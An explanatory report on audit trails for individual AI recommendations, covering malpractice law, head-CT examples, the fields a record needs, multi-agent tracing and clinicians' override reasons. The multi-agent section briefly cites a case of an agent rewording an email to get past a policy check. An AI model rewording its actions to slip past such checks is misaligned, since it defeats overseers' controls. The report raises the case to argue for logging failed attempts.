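# Audit trails for individual AI recommendations: what courts, regulators and boards need from them

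## What a decision record is and who asks for one

Hospitals, lenders, insurers and employers use AI systems to make recommendations about individual people, such as a diagnosis, a refusal of credit or the rejection of a job candidate. Often a person still makes the final decision. A decision record is the stored account of one such recommendation and of what people did with it. It matters when somebody disputes the decision, sometimes years later, and the people involved have forgotten it or remember it differently.

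Suppose a patient has a CT scan of the head in an emergency department, and an AI tool flags a possible bleed inside the skull. The radiologist reads the scan as normal, the hospital sends the patient home, and a bleed that was there all along causes permanent brain damage. The patient's lawyer will want to know what the tool showed, when, to whom, and why the radiologist did not follow it. The outcome alone doesn't answer these questions. The flag may have reached the radiologist's screen before the report went out or twenty minutes later, or it may have gone to a worklist that nobody was watching. The radiologist may have looked at the marked spot and taken it for a harmless calcification, or may never have opened the marked image.

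There are few real precedents, but researchers have put almost exactly this case to mock jurors. The jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

Dismissing a flag can be reasonable, because many flags are wrong. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The best tool flagged 198 scans, 39 of them wrongly, and caught 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first human reader, typically a resident on call, had missed. The weakest flagged 213 scans, 105 of them wrongly, and caught 3 of the 24. Dismissing every flag would have been wrong about four times in five with the best tool and about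 half the time with the weakest. Many of the false flags marked artefacts or normal anatomy that a human reader can easily rule out. The fact that an AI flagged a scan is therefore weak evidence until one knows which AI it was. The study was retrospective and the hospital was not using any of the tools in its daily work, so the figures measure the quality of the flags but not how radiologists respond to them.

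*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study across several centres, found a sharper form of the same tension. The AI services caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, but missed 45 that the radiologists caught. They also wrongly flagged 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, against 0.17% for the radiologists. A radiologist working with such a tool has to overrule it routinely, and may in one of those cases dismiss a real bleed, with disastrous results.

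### Record, log, documentation, explanation

People use these four words loosely, and much confusion about AI accountability comes from treating one of the things they name as a substitute for another.

Technical documentation describes a product. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital (an explanatory passage before the binding text) from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI systems. The recital lists the contents of this documentation as the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and how the provider trained, tested and validated it. It mentions automatic logs separately. For the head-CT tool, the documentation would include the intended use and the error rates from validation, but nothing specific to our patient. Model cards and datasheets, the short public summaries that AI developers publish about their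 models and data, are in the same category, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a trail of individual events to complement them.

A system log is a list of events that the software records automatically, such as "scan received", "analysis finished" and "notification sent". Engineers mostly use it to find faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that logging emits events for people to read while debugging, whereas an audit needs structured evidence that someone can use to adjudicate, with one record for each decision. It criticises the common practice of merely labelling a stream of log entries "for compliance".

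Even a detailed log can be incomplete, because the records of one decision usually lie in different systems. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls this the Fragmented Trace Problem. Machine-learning software logs the model's run, rule engines log which rules fired, and monitoring tools log the health of the servers, but nothing requires these logs to be linked. In our hospital, the records would probably be split among the image archive, the AI vendor's server, the reporting software and the patient's chart. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered the whole decision. That result depends partly on his criteria, since he is proposing his own format and it is the only one that passes his test. One of the existing formats, built for clinical AI, stores the model's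 version, its result and a confidence score, but the fields he lists for it include none for what the clinician did, which is a gap by any criteria.

A decision record would bring those fragments together for one patient and one scan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a standard for autonomous AI agents that is also usable here: authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify a decision after the fact. Reconstruction here means establishing from the record what the system received, produced and displayed. The next section covers the fields this requires.

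An explanation is for the person affected by a decision. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, such as a refused borrower, can ask for a clear account of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that this right does not cover how the system arrived at its output. A lender could therefore satisfy the Article with an explanation that would be of no use to an engineer looking for a fault. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats records and explanations separately in its guidance. It advises organisations to document their use of AI so that they have evidence of how a decision came about, and also to keep an audit trail of whom they gave explanations to and how. Without a record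 of the decision, nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate.

Mahale distinguishes a general description of a system from a record of what it did on a single occasion. The AI Act requires logs of events and a general description of how a system's components fit together, but it does not require a record of how those components worked together on a particular occasion. A person contesting a decision would most want that record.

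### Who is involved and who comes asking

Four parties appear throughout this report. The provider develops the AI system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital, lender or employer, uses the system. The professional, here the radiologist, receives the recommendation and follows or overrides it. The affected person is the one the resulting decision is about.

An Alabama case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, had all four. According to the judgment on FindLaw, HeartWise developed heart-screening software and licensed it to clinics. Clinic staff entered test data, the software generated a report, and a physician used the report together with their own medical judgment. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reports that the patient was a young adult whose relatives had congenital heart defects. The software rated the patient's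 heart "normal", the physicians went along with that result, and the patient died within weeks. A decision record has to serve for this case and for the reverse, as in the head-CT case, where the tool was right and the professional departed from it.

Who should pay is disputed. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The association would hold vendors responsible, along with hospitals that make a tool compulsory. Its framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle which side covers the other's losses (Bruce 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible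 for monitoring. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it as a company answers for its human staff.

Whichever view prevails, somebody will have to prove facts about a single occasion, such as whether the hospital required the tool and whether the physician used it as intended. The proposed shield may not even help our radiologist, who overruled the product when it was right, because the product did not injure the patient.

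Three audiences may ask for the evidence. A court wants to know whether a particular party was at fault in this case and whether that fault caused the harm. A regulator wants to know whether the system is safe and works as its provider declared, across everyone it is used on. A company's board wants to know whether serious problems reach it in time and whether management deals with them.

Courts, regulators and boards need different information, so a record built for one can easily fail another. If the hospital keeps every flag with its time and the final diagnosis, a regulator could calculate error rates, but a court could not learn from those records why the radiologist dismissed this flag. A full account of the one scan, including the radiologist's reasons, would help the court but be almost useless to the regulator, because a single miss is compatible with an excellent tool or a terrible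 one. The board would probably see a quarterly figure for how often radiologists override the tool, in which this patient's case accounts for a fraction of a percentage point.

### The law in brief

Most disputes over medical harm belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists four things a patient suing for malpractice must prove: duty, breach, causation and loss. A radiologist's duty to a patient is rarely in doubt, and the loss is not in doubt in our example. Breach means falling below the standard of care by doing what a reasonably careful professional would not have done, which is the test for negligence. Mello and Guha write that where AI is involved, the patient must show that the decision to follow or depart from the model's prediction was unreasonable. What the radiologist saw, and what he or she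 knew about the tool's reliability, bear directly on this. Causation depends heavily on timing. If the flag arrived too late for treatment to help, ignoring it did not cause the loss.

To sue the manufacturer, a patient brings a product liability claim, which alleges that the product was defective. These claims have been hard to bring for software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it is not a tangible object. Most US states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. The patient has to show how and why the error occurred, not just that the output was wrong. The systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* also finds that the opacity of these systems undermines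 attempts to establish causation and leaves it uncertain whether the physician or the developer was at fault.

Opacity matters less here than it may seem, though, because nobody needs to open up the model in the head-CT case to find out whether the flag appeared on the right screen before the radiologist signed the report. The answer could change who is to blame. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, one of the cases Mello and Guha describe, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. If our tool found the bleed but displayed it badly, the patient may have a case against the provider. If the hospital sent the alerts to the wrong place, the case is against the hospital. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, frames the courts' question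 as whether the harm came from the clinician's use of the tool, the tool itself, or some combination of the two.

In the United States, the parties obtain such facts through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. Discovery cannot recover data that was never stored, so if no one recorded when the flag appeared, the parties have to rely on testimony.

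### The duty in one place, the evidence in another

The party who must account for a decision may never have had the evidence to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an analysis published in November by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes this its central point about EU law. It argues that the law is getting better at settling which organisation bears the duty, but that perhaps no one can reconstruct the decision, because an AI-assisted decision usually comes out of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions, and different organisations control different links.

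Companies that connect an AI service to their own systems often log its inputs and outputs but not the model's version, the prompt (the instructions given to a language model), the documents it retrieved, the configuration, the thresholds or any processing applied to the output afterwards. Hosted models run on the provider's servers, and providers update or replace them. A system that the deployer tested in spring may therefore behave differently in autumn, and without version records it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a contested result.

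In the Stockholm radiology study, vendors set the thresholds, the scores above which their tools raised a flag. A hospital that stored only "flag: yes" could not say afterwards whether a flagged bleed had scored just above the threshold or near the maximum, and a radiologist's decision to dismiss it might look quite different in the two cases. The American Medical Association also warns, in Bettelheim's report, that plausible recommendations may rest on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that physicians may have no way to verify what the system received.

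The AI Act does little to close this gap, and in one respect it writes the gap into law. As Mahale reads Article 86, the deployer owes the explanation, while the provider, who has the best access to the system's internals, owes the affected person nothing under that Article. The duties to retain logs cover only logs under a party's own control, so when several outside services contribute to a decision, no one may hold the whole trace. The gap is worse for now because the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging duty for the systems it covers starts only on 2 December 2027.

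That leaves contracts, and Mello and Guha observed in 2024 that hospitals were in a buyer's market and could use licensing agreements to demand information from AI developers. They could ask, for example, what the model assumes about its input data, how the developer validated it and how to audit its performance. These demands are sensible but mostly concern the product in general. To reconstruct one night's scan, a hospital would also have to negotiate for the version, threshold and score behind each flag. Licences can also protect the developer. In *Sampson*, the agreement gave the physicians final responsibility for decisions, and the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer partly on that ground.

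## What one entry has to contain

A hospital that wants its AI vendor to hand over the data behind each flag has to know which data to ask for. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) offers a usable test, which is to leave one field out of an otherwise complete record and see what a later reader can no longer do. Brandes wants that reader to be able to explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, derive it again, and challenge it. A field belongs in the record if leaving it out makes at least one of these impossible.

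### The fields, in the order of the decision

The entry opens with identifiers for the decision, the patient and the scan, and with the time of each event. Every system that holds part of the evidence has to use the same identifiers. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which deals with AI-written descriptions of company data, proposes a shared session identifier that links the evidence, the AI's arguments, the decision and every human edit, so one query returns them all. Without a shared identifier, someone has to match the AI server's log to the radiology report by patient and approximate time, which can go wrong if the patient had two scans that night. The systems' clocks also have to agree. If the AI server's clock runs ten minutes ahead of the reporting software's, a flag that arrived just before the radiologist signed will seem to have arrived afterwards.

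The entry also has to record the input as the system received it, which may differ from what the hospital holds. Suppose the image archive sent the tool only 30 of a scan's 34 images, and the bleed was in the missing four. Unless the entry lists the images that arrived, nobody can tell whether the model or the network failed. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that a decision trace shows what the system saw, not what it should have seen. The entry therefore also needs a pointer to the source, so that an investigator can compare it with the archive and notice the missing images.

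Many designs store a hash of the input instead of the input itself. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if the data change. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that arrange care, such as a place in a nursing facility. The system hashes the patient's data before the agent proposes anything, so any later change to what was known at that moment can be detected. But a hash can only confirm that two inputs are the same. If the hospital has since deleted a scan, no one can use the hash to find out what was on it. Solozobov acknowledges that his own schema has this limit and recommends keeping encrypted copies, with the keys in escrow, wherever an auditor may need the content.

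The entry also needs the exact version of the model and the settings in force. For the head-CT tool, these are the software release and the threshold. For a language model, they also include the prompt, the settings that control how varied the answers are, and the documents the system looked up before answering, each as it stood at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* gives the example of a hypothetical assistant that drafts notes after patients' visits. When follow-up of abnormal test results starts to run late, the hospital's safety office wants to know whether the drafts left out recommendations. It can't investigate properly without knowing which version and which prompt template produced the drafts.

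The entry also needs the model's version and settings so that someone can replay the decision. A conventional image classifier returns the same output for the same input, so a replay can confirm the entry. A language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer differently the second time, so the entry has to include the answer itself. Even a perfect replay doesn't show whether the model was fit for this use. Recording the version helps a reviewer judge that, because it lets them look up the error rates that applied on the day of the decision.

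The output field should hold the result, the score and the threshold together. Solozobov describes a fraudulent payment that goes through because it scores 0.72 for fraud risk and the threshold for review is 0.75. An investigator needs both numbers to work out whether the model scored the payment badly or somebody set the threshold badly. The score is not normally a probability, so unless someone has calibrated the model, a score of 0.63 for a bleed on a scan does not mean that 63% of scans with that score show one.

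The entry should also make clear what kind of result the tool can give. The FDA's *Indications for Use*, the US device regulator's statement of purpose for a head-CT product called Annalise Enterprise, describes an output for the whole scan, which is sent to the software that orders the worklist. Because the output is not tied to a place on the image, a later reader should not assume that the radiologist ignored a mark there. The product looks for a listed set of bleeds, so the absence of a flag does not mean the scan is normal. Brandes wants every record to state such limits explicitly, because later readers tend to read too much into a status.

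A court may care more about what appeared on the screen than about anything the model computed. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) specifies how medical software exchanges data. Its *AI Results* profile standardises how imaging software stores AI findings and sets minimum requirements for displaying them. A workstation that conforms to the profile can show the flag, but conformance doesn't establish that it showed this flag to this radiologist before the report went out. Some system therefore has to log what appeared (a warning, a reordered list, a marked image), on which screen, when, and who had it open. Without that field, nobody can distinguish a radiologist who rejected the flag from one who never saw it.

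The last fields link the recommendation to the final report, the hospital's next steps and the patient's outcome. A reviewer needs the report to tell whether the radiologist followed the tool, and the outcome to tell which of them was right. Imaging standards have been slow to cover this link. Kammerer (2025) reports that nine organisations tested connections between eight systems at an event in Trieste in 2024 and found they needed a new profile for passing on radiologists' assessments of AI findings. The resulting profile, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)*, has been open for trial use since June 2025.

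A registry run by the American College of Radiology collects AI results together with the radiology report and the reporting physician's name, but only once the report has "final" status (Bialecki, 2024, *Assess AI Ingest Specification*). Waiting for the final report makes sense for measuring a tool's accuracy. But if a hospital sends patients home at night based on a resident's preliminary reading, and that reading leads to harm, the registry would not contain it.

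Outcomes arrive days or months later and should not be added to the original entry. Solozobov puts them in separate, linked entries. The reason, according to Brandes, is that a reader can't tell an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalisation. One of the automatic checks in *Record Sufficiency* therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. The outcome matters most when the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, because until the patient comes back, that entry looks exactly like the entry for a healthy patient.

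### A complete entry, and the same entry with two fields missing

Every value in the following entry is invented, including the name of the tool.

| Field | Invented value | System that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and scan | Entry 4417; patient P-209; head CT taken 14 March 2026, 02:11 | Image archive |
| Input received | 02:14:05; 34 of 34 images; hash stored, original in the archive | AI server |
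| Model and version | BleedFlag 4.2.1 | AI server |
| Settings | Threshold 0.50 | AI server |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | None (not a language model) | None |
| Output | 02:16:30; suspected bleed, left temporal lobe; score 0.63 | AI server |
| Display | 02:17:02, warning on the worklist; 02:21:48, radiologist R-118 opens the marked image for 9 seconds | Viewing software |
| Human response | Override; reason: "calcification" | Reporting software |
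| Final report | 02:24:10; R-118 signs "no bleed" | Reporting software |
| Action | 03:05; patient goes home | Patient's chart |
| Outcome (linked entry, 16 March) | Second CT shows a bleed at the marked spot; reviewers can see it on the first scan | Patient's chart |

With all of this recorded, the two sides in a lawsuit would have little to dispute about the sequence of events. The flag was on the worklist seven minutes before the radiologist signed. The radiologist opened the marked image, looked at it for nine seconds, mistook the bleed for a calcification and signed about two minutes later. The experts could then argue about whether a careful radiologist would have done the same.

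Without the display field, the typed reason still suggests that the radiologist knew about the flag, but it doesn't show whether he or she opened the marked image or merely read the warning and guessed. The reason may also be missing, since human review often leaves no structured rationale, as Wu and colleagues observe. Then all that remains is an output at 02:16:30 and a signature at 02:24:10. Those times fit a radiologist who studied the spot and judged it harmless, but they fit equally well a warning that sat on a list nobody had open. The second explanation would point to the hospital's set-up rather than the radiologist.

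If the entry includes the display but omits the model version, the sequence of events survives, but nobody can replay the scan because nobody knows which release to run. The radiologist may say in defence that the tool constantly flagged calcifications. That could be true of release 4.2.1 but not 4.2.2, and without the version neither side can find the error rates that would settle it. The entry still has the score and threshold, but 0.63 may not mean the same thing from one release to the next. Error rates differed widely between the tools in the Stockholm study, and if they differ as much between releases, knowing the version could change how reasonable the override looks.

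Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this problem in *Auditable Agents*. Suppose the hospital requires radiologists to open every flagged image before signing. Checking the records against that rule can show that someone complied, that someone violated it, or that the matter is undecidable. Their short proof shows that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the steps that could bear on the rule records it, the result is always "undecidable", however many other events the system logs. So if the format leaves out the display, the hospital can never check its own rule for any scan, not just for one that leads to a lawsuit.

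### What the published schemas cover, and what anyone has tested

No published schema that comes close to this list would produce the whole entry, and none of those below is an official standard of the kind that ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to provide for AI logging. The most detailed is the Decision Event Schema, which Solozobov sets out in his paper on decision traces. It has six groups of fields:

- the context, meaning the inputs with their sources and versions;
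- the logic, meaning the rules or the model, with its prediction and confidence;
- the boundary, meaning the other systems that fed the decision or used it;
- indicators of quality, such as how complete and how fresh the input was;
- the human override;
- the time, with the data that protect the entry against tampering.

Only ten fields are compulsory. For routine decisions, Solozobov allows a "lightweight" entry of 200 to 500 bytes, which can leave out the input, the model version and the score. When a person overrides the system, the entry must also record the original output, the human's decision, the time, the person and the reason. The format therefore requires more detail when human and machine disagree than when they agree, even if both miss the bleed. However, Solozobov recommends fuller entries for every decision of a high-risk system. He introduced the tiers for systems that make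 decisions very quickly, and puts the limit for complete entries at roughly 100,000 a second. A hospital needs far fewer than that, so it has no technical reason to use lightweight entries.

The schema has no field to record that the output was displayed. It measures the time to an override from the system's output, not from when a person could first see it. It also requires a yes or no on whether an override occurred. If our radiologist never saw the flag and reported the scan as normal, "yes" would imply a judgment that nobody made, while "no" would hide the fact that the report contradicted the tool. Solozobov does credit the existing format for clinical AI with recording whether a radiologist signed off on an AI finding or ignored it, despite the gap in his list of that format's fields.

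Apart from surveying existing formats, Solozobov only estimated the speed of his own from other people's benchmarks of tamper-evident logs, which mostly used much smaller entries. He reports no measurements of a working implementation. The schema also excludes generative systems with open-ended outputs, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that drafts radiology reports.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* uses the same six groups to compare how many of them four types of system fill without extra logging. Solozobov scored the four types himself. Systems of fixed rules fill five of the six groups (0.83), mixtures of rules and machine learning fill three (0.50), conventional machine learning with a human reviewer fills one (0.17), and teams of AI agents fill none. Our head-CT tool belongs to the third type. A good record is still possible for it, because Solozobov rates the other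 five groups as partly fillable, which in his scheme means that somebody has to add the logging.

I would not put much weight on the exact figures. In the schema, "boundary" means the links between systems, but Solozobov scores it as the thresholds in a rule or the learned dividing line of a model. The score for this group is therefore weak evidence of whether a hospital could fill in the field. The order of the four types is more robust. It stays the same if partly fillable groups earn half a point, and written rules are plausibly easier to document than a neural network.

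*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a trail that covers a model from its training data to its deployment and updates. Its distinctive feature is that it records human decisions about the model as separate events. An approval records who allowed a release and for what use. A waiver records who suspended a normal control, on what conditions and for how long. An attestation records a formal statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. In our case, the trail could show who approved the threshold of 0.50 and whether anybody waived a local test before the tool went live. Even a perfect entry for the scan would not contain this information, which could shift the blame from the radiologist to the people who installed the tool.

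The trail would be a poor substitute for the entry, though, because its core fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but not the patient or the case. The three researchers who proposed it built a small software library that logs training runs, requests to a model and the model's responses, and gives managers a command for entering approvals and waivers. This shows that programmers can add such a trail to common tools with little effort. The researchers leave to future work whether auditors would use it and whether it would change anyone's behaviour. A hospital needs both kinds of record, linked by a shared deployment identifier so that someone can trace a scan to the approvals behind it.

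Few studies have measured how much a decision record adds to an ordinary log. *Brain API* (2026), which describes software that applies an organisation's policies to the actions of AI agents, compared the two on six questions an auditor might ask. Its own records contained the answers to all six, and the log contained the answers to two. Part of that gap comes from the choice of questions, since two concerned alternatives, which the software behind the log has no access to. More impressively, the record alone was enough to derive the decision again in all ten cases tested. This works for decisions made by applying policies, but repeating a neural network's reading of a scan also requires the network itself.

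None of these formats can guarantee that people will write anything useful in it. Brandes reduced three sample records to the minimum that one of Brandes's own earlier schemas would accept, which left them with no claim, rule, reason or route for a challenge. Brandes also falsified a sincere record by changing a split vote to a unanimous one and adjusting the related fields to match, and it passed every automatic check. Real records have similar faults. Online platforms in the European Union must give reasons when they remove content, and their public database has a field for why the content broke the rule. In 18 of the 25 entries Brandes examined, no free text gave that reason. One entry had the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample is tiny and a language model did the first coding, but a tired radiologist could treat a compulsory box the same way.

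### When several agents share one decision

So far we have considered one system that makes one recommendation at one moment. Suppose instead that the hospital uses a team of AI agents. A coordinating agent receives the scan. It asks a second agent to fetch the patient's earlier reports, a third to look for bleeds and a fourth to draft the new report. The third agent finds a possible bleed. The fourth reads in an old report that the patient has a calcification in that area, and leaves the bleed out of the draft, which the radiologist then signs.

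It is hard to say which step was the recommendation. The radiologist saw only the draft, and an entry for the draft would show an AI and a human agreeing that the scan was normal. Solozobov calls this "decision diffusion", where one decision becomes a branching chain of smaller ones, each with its own input and output. Each agent keeps its own log, often in its own format and without a common identifier, and may discard its instructions and working notes when the task ends. The surviving logs would show that the fourth agent wrote a draft, but not what entitled it to drop a finding.

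*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that the link from the last action in a chain of agents back to the human's original request can be lost even when every agent has a valid identity. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

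The usual remedy is to have each agent write its own entry and to link the entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a workable set of fields. Each entry has an identifier shared across the whole job, one for the agent's own task and one for the task that called it. It also records the identities of the calling and called agents, the permissions in use and the result. The linked entries form a tree, so an investigator could start from the draft report, trace the calling tasks up to the coordinating agent, and then go down to the agent that found the bleed, where the discarded flag is recorded.

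Such a tree shows which agent called which, but not what each agent relied on. The links between entries can't establish whether the old report caused the fourth agent to drop the bleed. The tree can also mislead if it contains only the steps that succeeded. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewords the message and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, nobody can tell an ordinary message from one that the agent reworded to get round the rule. The entries therefore have to include failed attempts, retries and approvals.

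The time logging takes is a weak excuse for leaving these out. Nian and colleagues report on a program that intercepts and checks each action of an agent, then records the action, its result and the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But it recorded which agent carried out an action more reliably than the chain of requests behind it, and reconstructing that chain afterwards works badly. They also tested a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. With all the agents' names removed, its attributions were correct between 21.5% and 24.5% of the time. The alternatives reached 4.17% at most, but even the better method is far too inaccurate to support assigning blame.

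Solozobov proposes extending his schema with linked traces and a record of what each agent was authorized to do. Nobody has built the extension, and even as designed it would make only four of the six groups partly fillable. It also depends on every agent in the chain writing its entries. If the agent that drafts the report runs on an outside company's servers, the hospital can log what it sent and what came back, but it can't make the company's agent record what happened in between.

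## Recording the human response, and how jurors judge it

In the invented entry for the head CT, only one row records the radiologist's part in the decision: "Override; reason: 'calcification'". Much of a malpractice case could depend on that row. Software can record whether the person accepted, changed or overrode the recommendation, what reason they gave, how long they looked, and what they thought before they saw the AI's output. Hospitals have long experience with the first two, because prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and asks those who override a warning to say why. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, and a doctor may treat a neural network's flag with more respect. But the buttons and reason boxes are much the same, and researchers have compared what doctors entered in them with what the doctors did next.

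### What a click proves

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 1,243 alerts shown to primary care doctors when they opened the charts of patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Each alert recommended a prescription. The doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and put off another 14.6% until the next visit. Clicking "accept" only moved the prescription into a basket to await a signature. Doctors signed between 12% and 39% of these prescriptions, depending on the drug and whether the patient already took it. A record that ended at "accepted" would therefore have included many prescriptions that were never issued.

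The override button was no more reliable. Some doctors overrode the alert and typed "done" or "already discussed", which the researchers classed as agreement. Doctors who saw the alerts signed orders in line with the advice more often than doctors who never saw them (49.9% against 34.6%), and the researchers suspect that some dismissed the alert and placed the order through the ordinary screen. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed a prescription by mistake. One patient found a blood-pressure drug on their medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it.

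An "accept" click also doesn't show how much the AI influenced the decision. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians making treatment decisions with AI information, separates confirmation, where the clinician already had a plan and the AI agreed with it, from acceptance, where the clinician had no plan and adopted the AI's. Both would produce the same log entry. In *Sampson*, where physicians went along with a "normal" result from heart-screening software, a court would want to know which had happened.

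People also differ in how readily they click. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists worked with AI suggestions for the wording of their reports. Two accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions and the third accepted 41%. If our radiologist dismisses most flags, a reviewer learns little about this scan from one more dismissal, but if the radiologist dismisses only one flag a month, the dismissal suggests that something on the image was convincing. The click proves only that somebody using a certain account pressed a certain button at a certain time. Anything else a reviewer concludes from it is an inference, which other entries can strengthen.

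### Whether the reasons are true

At two hospitals in Riyadh, doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million medication alerts in two and a half years. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined the reasons the doctors gave. For 37.7% of the overrides, the doctor chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu. For another 43.4% the reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. About four-fifths of the entries therefore contain no reason. Doctors typed something in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

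Two pharmacists examined 307 of the alerts and judged that the doctors had been right to override 79% of them, so the doctors do not seem to have been careless with patients. Inpatient doctors faced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered, too many for anyone to write a thoughtful sentence about each.

A plausible reason for overriding an alert may hurt a doctor more than a blank field if the chart doesn't support it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared the reasons for overriding drug-interaction alerts with patients' charts at primary care practices in Boston. In 121 appropriate overrides, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the chart showed the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). The study sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the average prescriber may do better. The same reason accounted for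 33% of overrides in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study at another hospital, where free text made up 0.6%. In court, a patient's lawyer could put the promise to monitor next to a chart with no test in it.

Slight and colleagues also found that prescribers who chose "other" left the explanation blank in 80 of 98 cases, although the software asked for one. In 70 of those 80, the study's reviewers found a possible reason elsewhere in the patient's notes. A reviewer who finds no reason in the decision record should therefore check the patient's notes before concluding that there was none.

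Making the reason optional does not solve the problem. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Belgian hospital that gave its staff an AI assistant and invited them to rate its answers. Feedback dwindled once the assistant went from a pilot with 28 physicians to routine use by more than a thousand people.

Requiring a reason is more realistic for head CT than for prescribing, because radiologists would have to give one far less often. With the tools in the Stockholm study, a radiologist who dismissed every false flag would have to explain one to three scans in every hundred. The reason should describe something a later reader can check, such as "calcification at the marked spot, unchanged since the 2024 scan". If the radiologist promises an action as part of the reason, the record should link to that action.

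*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, goes further by endorsing advice that clinicians should record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one, and that "the system said so" should not count as a reason. Such a record would have been useful in *Sampson*, but clinicians would have to give a reason for every scan, and the Riyadh figures suggest that those reasons would often be perfunctory.

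### Time spent, and a first opinion

Viewing software can log how long an image was open. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists' median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations the AI tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those it left unclassified and 99 seconds for those where it warned them of a possible cancer they had passed as clear. The software could not measure reading times without AI, so these figures don't show whether the "normal" tag made radiologists hurry.

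Our radiologist had the marked image open for nine seconds, which a lawyer could make sound negligent. But the German times cover a whole examination, while the nine seconds cover one image from a scan that the radiologist may have studied for several minutes. A log also can't show whether someone was looking at the screen or answering the phone. Very short times are stronger evidence that a file wasn't read, as in the dispute over how quickly doctors at the insurer Cigna refused claims, because nobody can read a file in less than a certain time.

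The German system also recorded how radiologists responded to the AI, which is more valuable than recording time. The radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing the regions the AI had marked as suspicious. If the radiologist judged it clear and the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the region and asked the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists saw this warning in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The record of each such case contains the radiologist's first opinion, the AI's rating and the final decision, in that order. Two of the researchers worked for Vara, the tool's maker, and radiologists chose when to use it. Both facts matter when assessing the study's claims about cancer detection, but they don't affect whether the workflow can produce such a record.

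Much of this is lost if only the final decision is recorded. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, giving a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. They corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, and the clinician changed it anyway. Nobody could have found that out without a record of the first diagnosis.

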